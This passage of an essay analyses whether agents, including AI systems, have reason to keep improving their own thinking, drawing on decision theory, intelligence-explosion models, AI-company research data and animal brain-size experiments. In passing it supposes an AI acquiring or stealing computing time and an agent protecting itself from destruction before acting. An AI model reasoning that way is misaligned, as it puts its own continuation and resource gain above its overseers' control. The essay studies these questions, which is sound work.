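The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible ways of achieving a goal. If a robot must bet on whether a door will open more than 30 times in its next 100 attempts, its choice shows something about how often the door opens. Enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probability, even if the agent hasn't written it down anywhere.

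By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that one can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent whose only goals are ones it must achieve with its next action, even if it is perfect at them. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to succeed.

They also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents that could handle deeper goals had more accurate models, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow.

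The theorem shows that an agent needs an accurate picture of the world to succeed at long and complicated projects, which seems to support Omohundro. But it doesn't show that this competence is worth acquiring. A robot that can't complete a 10,000-step repair might do better to fetch the engineer than to learn how. Richens and colleagues themselves stress the difficulty, concluding that training an agent for a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and may be much harder. An agent that estimates a probability of 0.5 by counting needs about 2,500 observations to get a typical error of 0.01, and it needs as many for every similarly uncertain step it has to understand.

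Depth also depends on the number of sub-goals, not on how long the goal takes. A goal of waiting a million years and then pressing a button has very few sub-goals, while a chess opening that takes a minute has a dozen. The theorem is about agents that can switch between many goals. An agent that only makes paperclips can remain ignorant of everything that doesn't affect paperclips, and even a versatile agent need not learn about rare events. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove.

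### Astronomical stakes

The longest horizon anyone has seriously used in such an argument is the lifetime of the galaxies. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The loss is about 10²⁹ lives if the energy of its stars would run computers that simulate human minds, and more than 10¹³ if only biological people count.

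Bostrom argued that whether the settlement happens at all matters far more than how soon it happens, despite this apparent reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

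If every year of the settled future is equally valuable, one percentage point of a billion years is worth 10 million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that people often use Bostrom's title for the loss from failure, although he used it for the loss from delay. It suggests calling the loss from failure "astronomical stakes".

Bostrom was writing about what utilitarians should do, not how long an agent should think, but his argument gives an agent with similar goals a strong reason to think before it acts. If a thousand years of planning would raise the chance of success by even a thousandth of a percentage point, that gain would justify a delay ten times as long.

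The planning would still end. Suppose the future will last a billion years, the agent has a 10% chance of failing, and each thousand-year round of planning halves that chance. The sixteenth round reduces the risk by an amount worth about 1,500 years, so it is worth the delay. The seventeenth is worth only about 760 years, so the agent should stop after 16,000 years. That is more than three times as long as writing has existed, but only about 0.0016% of the time available. A future a thousand times longer would justify only ten more rounds.

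An agent can also reduce the risk in ways other than planning. If it might be destroyed while it thinks, it should probably protect itself first. With a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, an agent that planned for a thousand years would lose almost 10% of its chance of success before it acted.

The argument covers only some goals. Bostrom requires that the goal add up value across lives, so that one good life counts no less because there are many others, and that it not discount the future. He thinks the conclusion still holds if only a significant part of the goal adds up value this way, or if there is "some degree" of discounting. But the discount rate has to be small. An agent that discounts by 1% a year values an endless future only as much as about a hundred years at full value, so an extra percentage point in the chance of success justifies a delay of about one year instead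 of 10 million. It justifies a decade's delay only if the agent discounts by no more than about 0.1% a year.

The argument also doesn't cover agents whose goals concern particular things that won't last. Bostrom considers utilitarians who care mainly about people who already exist or will exist anyway. They have to balance avoiding a catastrophe against the need to hurry, since the people they want to help are growing old. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is also outside the argument, because a galaxy is worth no more to it than a kilogram of wire.

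### Discounting the cost as well as the benefit

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that an agent can discount the future and still never lose interest in long projects. He imagines an agent with a constant discount factor that keeps sending out probes to collect resources. Because nothing travels faster than light, its resources can't grow exponentially, so the discounting must eventually outpace the growth, and resources collected in the very distant future are worth almost nothing to the agent now. But the resources spent on sending a probe at that time are discounted by about the same factor, so another probe can still be worthwhile.

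According to Bostrom, the resources that a probe launched in 100 million years will bring back are worth next to nothing today, but so are the resources needed to launch it. The same discount factor shrinks both, so discounting doesn't change whether the launch is worthwhile.

He was writing about resources, but the point also applies to cognition, and it works in both directions. At a discount factor of 0.999, the first improvement in the calculation above is worth 10 units and costs 100. The agent should decline it today and should decline the same offer in a million periods. The decision depends on the time between incurring the cost and receiving the benefit, not on how far away both are. In another footnote, Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate could lead even an unrivalled superintelligence to leave some technology undeveloped.

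Discounting alone can't explain why an agent would improve its mind for a while and then stop. Something else has to change, such as the size of the next improvement, the resources it requires, or the time the agent has left.

### Whether thinking has a natural end

All these calculations treat thinking as preparation for something else. The essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* rejects this view. Its author thinks it would be "profoundly weird" for history to consist of an age of thinking, or of minds making themselves smarter, followed by an age of using the results.

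An agent with a long future won't run out of problems to think about. There is no sign that the interesting questions in mathematics will be exhausted, and the question of how one should think is an infinite problem. The essay allows that something external could stop a mind from thinking, such as the eventual death of the universe or a disaster that kills everyone, but not that a mind could finish its thinking.

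That may well be true, but it supports the value claim more than the no-limit claim. Even if there is always a better way to think, it may not always be worth finding. An agent that makes paperclips has no use for most of mathematics. The improvements in the first column of the table never run out either, but the agent stops pursuing them because they become too small.

The essay's other reason is that thinking is largely a part of doing, since most of what advanced minds do and enjoy is thinking, including working on intellectual projects and becoming more skilled. For minds that value thinking for its own sake, the objection from cost is much weaker. A mathematician who loves proving theorems doesn't regard an afternoon of proving them as time lost. But better thinking is then part of the final goal, so the argument no longer shows that agents with very different goals will want it.

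A better version of the point doesn't depend on what the agent enjoys. Agents often learn by acting, as Lai and Robbins's doctors learn by treating patients, so learning need not end before work begins. The essay is probably right to reject separate ages of learning and work, at least for an agent with a long future. But thinking may not keep a large share of that future, since the share of treatments the doctors use as tests falls almost to nothing.

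The author partly concedes this, finding it plausible that intelligence will grow in a burst and then more slowly, and calling for a more careful economic analysis of the marginal benefits and costs of thinking. Even if that analysis pointed to a slowdown, the author might keep the intuition of "infinite potential for thinking better", but isn't sure. The author also guesses that the end of thinking, if there is one, is more than 10 billion years away at the 2024 rate of thought. So even if useful thought has a limit, an agent could be far from it for any period that matters to us.

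### Waiting until thinking is cheaper

Patience can also lead an agent to put off thinking. Suppose the cost of the earlier improvement, which adds 0.01 per period, starts at 100 units and falls by 1% each period. By waiting one period, the agent saves 1 unit and loses 0.01. It should keep waiting until the cost has fallen to 1 unit, which takes about 458 periods. Omohundro's remark that improvements are worth more the sooner an agent makes them is still true, but here the saving from waiting is larger than the loss.

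In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković took this idea to its extreme to try to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. The minimum energy needed to erase a unit of information falls with temperature, so the same amount of energy will allow more computation as the universe cools. They calculated that a civilisation which wants as much computation as possible could get about 10³⁰ times more by waiting until the far future. It would first expand to secure its raw materials and then go quiet. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

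*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes the physics. Computers have to get rid of the entropy, or disorder, they produce, and the hypothesis assumes that it must go into the cold background of space. The comment replies that many other systems in today's universe could absorb it, and that they couldn't absorb any more if the background were colder. If so, a civilisation could use those systems for its computing now and would gain nothing by sleeping first.

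*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have also objected to aestivation on grounds of opportunity cost. Stars keep burning while a civilisation sleeps, and it would lose that energy unless it first found a way to store it. Bostrom opened *Astronomical Waste* with the same kind of loss, describing suns that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". The civilisation would also have to guard its supplies against anyone who stayed awake.

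The physical objection doesn't affect the simpler calculation, which requires only that the cost of an improvement fall quickly enough. A patient agent may go a long time without improving itself while still intending to. It may end up with a better mind than an impatient agent would, because many improvements that weren't worth making at a cost of 100 units will be worth making at a cost of 1.

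## Whether better thinking pays for itself

In the examples so far, the agent improves its thinking by using resources it already has. A defender of endless improvement can object that each gain might make the next one easier to find, or might bring in more energy, material or money than the agent put into it. The need for resources would then hold an agent back only at the start.

I. J. Good raised this possibility in 1965, two years before he published his theorem about free information. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

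### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated Good's claim as a question about return on investment. An agent can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which then help it think better. Yudkowsky called the resulting gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and he argued that most disagreements about the intelligence explosion stem from different views of how large these returns are.

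Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction can sustain itself only if k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces, is at least 1. Fermi brought k up to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky stressed that he wasn't arguing from the analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

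The arithmetic is still useful for an agent deciding whether to improve itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement is worth 100 units and frees enough resources to make another worth 100 × k, which frees enough for a third worth 100 × k², and so on. The whole series is worth 200 if k is 0.5 and 1,000 if k is 0.9. The total has no limit only if k is 1 or more. An agent with a k of 0.9 should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1,000 units for an improvement that looks worth only 100 by itself. So feedback can make an improvement worthwhile even when each gain is smaller than the last.

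In one of three scenarios Yudkowsky described, an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). If w is a million, the gain is about 13.8, and reinvesting that gain adds roughly another 0.00001. People could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it wouldn't be worth the cost, since millions of such machines would achieve only slightly more than one. Both the no-limit claim and the pursuit claim would then be false.

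In an "intelligence combustion", AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy. Each AI contributes at most a tiny fraction of that progress, so it benefits mainly from what others discover. Such an agent might be wise to delay improving itself, because computing may get cheaper whether or not it does any research.

Yudkowsky himself argued for an "intelligence explosion". People have turned farming, science and computers into enormous wealth, but they have never been able to reinvest it in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He also pointed to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were far harder than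 the last. (A footnote calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".)

The comparison with people is a good reason to expect higher returns for an AI than for us, but it doesn't show whether those returns exceed what the AI could get by using the same computers for something else.

### When each doubling makes the next one faster

Economists have a standard way to make the question precise. Let r be the number of times that capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the effort that anyone has put in so far. If the improving system does the research itself, r determines whether progress speeds up:

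1. To double capability once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. But the system is now twice as capable, so it supplies effort twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
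|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 years in total, so capability would become infinite within four years. That is physically impossible, so if r is ever 2, it has to fall later.

An agent with r below 1 will improve more and more slowly, but it can still have good reason to improve itself. Suppose an agent has 100 years left, r is 0.5, and its output each year is proportional to its capability. It can either work or improve itself, but not both at once. Its first doubling of capability takes one year, the second two, the third four, and so on. If it never improves, it produces 100 units. Its best plan is to double its capability six times, which takes 63 years, and then work for the remaining 37 at 64 units a year, producing 2,368 units. The agent gains by spending most of its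 time improving itself, even though each doubling takes twice as long as the last. It stops after six because a seventh would take 64 years, which is more than it has left.

A high r doesn't guarantee that improvement is worthwhile either. Suppose r is 2 but the first doubling takes ten years, and the agent has only 15 years left. After one doubling, it would have five years to work at twice its original rate, producing 10 units instead of 15. It has no time for a second doubling, so it shouldn't begin.

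### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that growth would then be as fast and last as long as the hypothesis requires.

In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Something that grows by 2% a year, by contrast, takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks that a claim of such extreme growth needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that extending a past trend isn't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model of population growth implied that there would be infinitely many people by 2026.

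His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, and later catches take hours or days. He gives three examples:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, it led to less than one.
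- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the capacity of computer chips kept doubling every two years only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research. Each unit of research achieved one-eighteenth as much by the end.

*Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, reports his point that even small losses of productivity compound over many cycles of self-improvement. For example, if each cycle of research were 10% less productive than the one before, the twenty-first would be only about an eighth as productive as the first.

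But r can be high even when research productivity is falling. Chips are an example. In those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5. If the chips had done the research themselves, each doubling would have taken only 57% as long as the last.

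Chip capacity isn't the same as intelligence, though, and doubling it may add very little intelligence. Thorstad raises a similar doubt about the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. He asks what "intelligence" could mean for that claim to be true and also support the hypothesis.

His argument weakens the no-limit claim more than it weakens the pursuit claim. Someone fishing in an emptying pond should keep fishing as long as the next fish is worth the wait. Drug companies kept looking for new drugs when a billion dollars was no longer enough to develop even one, presumably because they expected a successful drug to earn more than it cost.

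*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, replies to recent philosophical critics. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also presents evidence that r could be high enough in machine learning for strong growth.

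A reader commenting on the draft paper found that it gave the lower end of a 90% range for r as 0.082 instead of 0.82. The corrected range runs from 0.82 to 2.42. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, and at the top it takes a third less time. So we can't tell from the data behind that estimate whether progress would speed up.

One critic in the comments also disputed the assumption that doubling effective computing power gives twice as many AI researchers, because identical copies of an AI would not bring different ideas and training, as new hires would. The author replied that copies of a talented engineer, Ava, could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less talented people. The critic granted that a few copies would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her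 blind spots.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much each doubling of capability raises research effort. If it raises effort by m doublings instead of one, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − m) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, this factor is 0.79 when m is 1, so progress accelerates, and 1.05 when m is 0.6, so progress gradually slows.

### What AI companies' own research shows

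AI systems now do a good deal of the work of improving AI, so researchers can make a first estimate of this feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether it is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs.

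Their estimate has three parts. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of capability, so their algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, which puts the return at about 1.

The second part is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the relation between computing power and scores that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

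The third part, how much each point adds to research effort, is the least certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 16 points lower than the company's Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

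At a gain of 9% per point, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research effort by almost half. To sustain an acceleration, each doubling of efficiency would also have to double research effort, which would require a gain of about 15% per point. So if outside inputs stopped growing today, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% a point. But an average over the whole period hides any recent rise, and they think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In METR (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't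 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a process has two stages that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only the second. The process will always take at least 50 hours, no matter how capable the AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to improve the first stage too. Some parts of a system are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient in that respect.

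The gains might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at problems with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at everything else. Such gains might do little to help an agent with a goal outside computing. A paperclip maker, for example, could keep getting better at rewriting its own code without learning anything more about bending wire.

The same model includes feedback through money. A more capable AI earns more, and its developer can use the revenue to buy more computers and data. If feedback through research alone supplies about 0.6 of what an acceleration needs, as the 9% figure implies, feedback through money would have to supply the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated that part. Better AI doesn't yet pay for itself in the literal sense. The researchers note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold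 a year, but that investors pay for most of what the companies spend.

We can learn something from these figures about how quickly improvement gets harder, which would matter to any agent that tried it, but they don't measure what an agent would choose for itself. At AI companies, people decide whether to build the next model, and the present model gives up nothing that it wants. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) points out that people use "self-improvement" for an AI revising its own answers, a model training on data it has generated, and a program rewriting its own code.

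The companies have roughly tripled their research effort each year, although the feedback is probably too weak to produce self-sustaining acceleration. They and their investors evidently expect better AI to be worth its price even without such acceleration.

### Improvements that return more than they use

Suppose an agent uses 50 kilograms of wire to improve itself, and the improvement soon brings in another 60. The agent then has everything it started with and ten kilograms more, so it can do whatever it could have done before. The reasoning behind Good's theorem about free information then applies again, because the agent can ignore what it has gained. Agents with widely different goals would therefore all have a reason to make the improvement, however much a kilogram of wire matters to them.

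This is the best reply to the objection from cost, but it works only if the agent gets back the same things it gave up, in time to use them. An improvement can return wire or electricity, but not the hour that an agent spent on it while the milk was needed at home. The attempt might also fail, or change the agent's goal. And if another use of the same 50 kilograms could bring in 80, the agent should do that first.

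Whether improvements in thinking keep gaining an agent more than they use up depends partly on physics, because all thinking takes energy that could have done other work. An agent that models the world in more detail or deliberates longer than it needs to has less energy left for everything else. In a competition for a fixed supply of energy, a fairly stupid agent could beat a clever one. Conceivably, the universe could even fill up with self-copying probes that have just enough intelligence to spread and consume whatever they find.

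One reply to the argument from physics is that intelligence also helps agents obtain energy. Humans think more than any other species on Earth and control far more of its resources, which would be hard to explain if thinking always wasted energy. The argument therefore depends on how much intelligence an agent needs, and that varies with what is left to discover.

An upgrade that only helps an agent use energy more efficiently is worth most to an agent that uses a lot of it, as with the algorithm that suited a power station but not a robot vacuum cleaner. But if the upgrade also showed the agent how to reach a large new source of energy, it could be worth having even if the agent had very little energy to begin with.

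Human history contains several discoveries of that kind, such as farming and fossil fuels. If known physics is roughly right, such discoveries can't continue forever, because at some point an agent will know how to use every source within reach. After that, better thinking can only help it use energy more efficiently, and efficiency has a limit. An agent that already gets 90% of the possible benefit from its energy can increase that benefit by at most about 11%. So an agent may have strong reasons to improve itself while it is discovering new sources, but very little reason afterwards.

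The locusts threaten the pursuit claim less than they seem to. Simple things might outlast clever ones, but it doesn't follow that a clever agent should make itself simple. It could build the probes as tools and keep its own mind. An agent can also have a great capacity for thought and use it only some of the time, if idle capacity takes little energy.

### Animals with better brains

Biologists have measured some of the drawbacks of better cognition by breeding animals for it. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested the idea that brain size reflects a balance between the advantages of thinking and the energy a brain uses. From each of three separate populations of guppies, they bred one line for large brains relative to body size and another for small ones.

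After only two generations, female guppies from the large-brained lines did better at a learning task. The researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of the tank and a card with four on the other, and placed food on the side with the right number. Later they showed the cards without the food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. The large-brained guppies also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and the large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

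The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the test had shown better learning. They suggested, among other things, that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained fish preferred four symbols from the start. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that the fish were fed only during the trials, and every fish ate every day. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference. In a further experiment, large-brained males learned a maze leading to females faster than small-brained males did.

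Other tests have had mixed results. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal* describes a test of 96 females from the seventh generation, in which the fish had to relearn the right choice each time the researchers switched it. Brain size did not predict their learning strategies, even though by the fifth generation the large-brained lines already had relative brain sizes about 15% greater than the small-brained lines, and about 12% more neurons. So the advantage of a larger brain may be limited to certain kinds of problem.

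Whether a larger brain benefits a guppy also depends on where it lives. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators than small-brained ones, but found no such difference in males. Where predators are common, a large-brained female may do better overall because she lives longer, even though she has fewer young. In a tank without predators, she still has smaller guts and fewer young, but her larger brain rarely helps her.

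Experiments on fruit flies found drawbacks too. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations for 51 generations in conditions that favoured flies able to learn by association, and the flies became better learners. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then found that the larvae of these flies competed less well than other larvae when food was scarce, so some could starve before they were able to use their learning ability as adults.

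The trade-off also appears when flies evolve under selection for something other than learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that young flies from long-lived lines were almost 40% worse at learning to associate smells. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that had adapted to poor food were also worse at learning. In both cases, learning ability seems to have declined without direct selection against it, as the flies became better at something else.

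Better learning doesn't always have large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps from fast-learning lines with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves, size or number of eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that the wasps gradually lost their learning advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it. *The quick are the dead* describes male worms that became better at learning smells and survived less well, but had more offspring. The paper's own study found that pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association lived longer in the wild.

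### From guppies to designed agents

These experiments measure how better cognition reduces reproduction, survival and growth. An agent that wants paperclips would not value any of those three things for its own sake.

The results may not carry over even to other animals. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the theory that large brains come at the expense of other organs, said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the results beyond guppies. Different species seem to support large brains in different ways.

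A designed agent can ease the burden of thinking in several ways that an animal can't. A program can load a planning method when it needs one and leave it in storage the rest of the time. A guppy has to feed its whole brain for life, though a sea squirt can digest part of its brain when it no longer needs it. A program can also copy an improvement to a thousand machines, which spreads the effort of finding it across all of them, while each guppy has to grow its own brain. And if a program runs short of energy, it may be able to buy more with what its better thinking earns, whereas a guppy with a larger brain has to make do with a smaller gut.

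Evolution is also more restricted than an engineer because it can only keep changes that are useful to the animals that first have them. It can't make fish worse for ten generations to make them much better in the eleventh, whereas an agent that can plan could accept such a loss. This is a reason to think that evolution missed many improvements that would have been worth the resources they required.

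Some of these limits also apply to machines. A larger model needs hardware and electricity while it runs, and a machine with a fixed supply of power has to take that power from something else, much as a guppy's larger brain takes energy from its gut. The value of an improvement also depends on the surroundings. An agent in a factory where nothing ever changes would gain little from better cognition, much like a large-brained guppy in a tank without predators.
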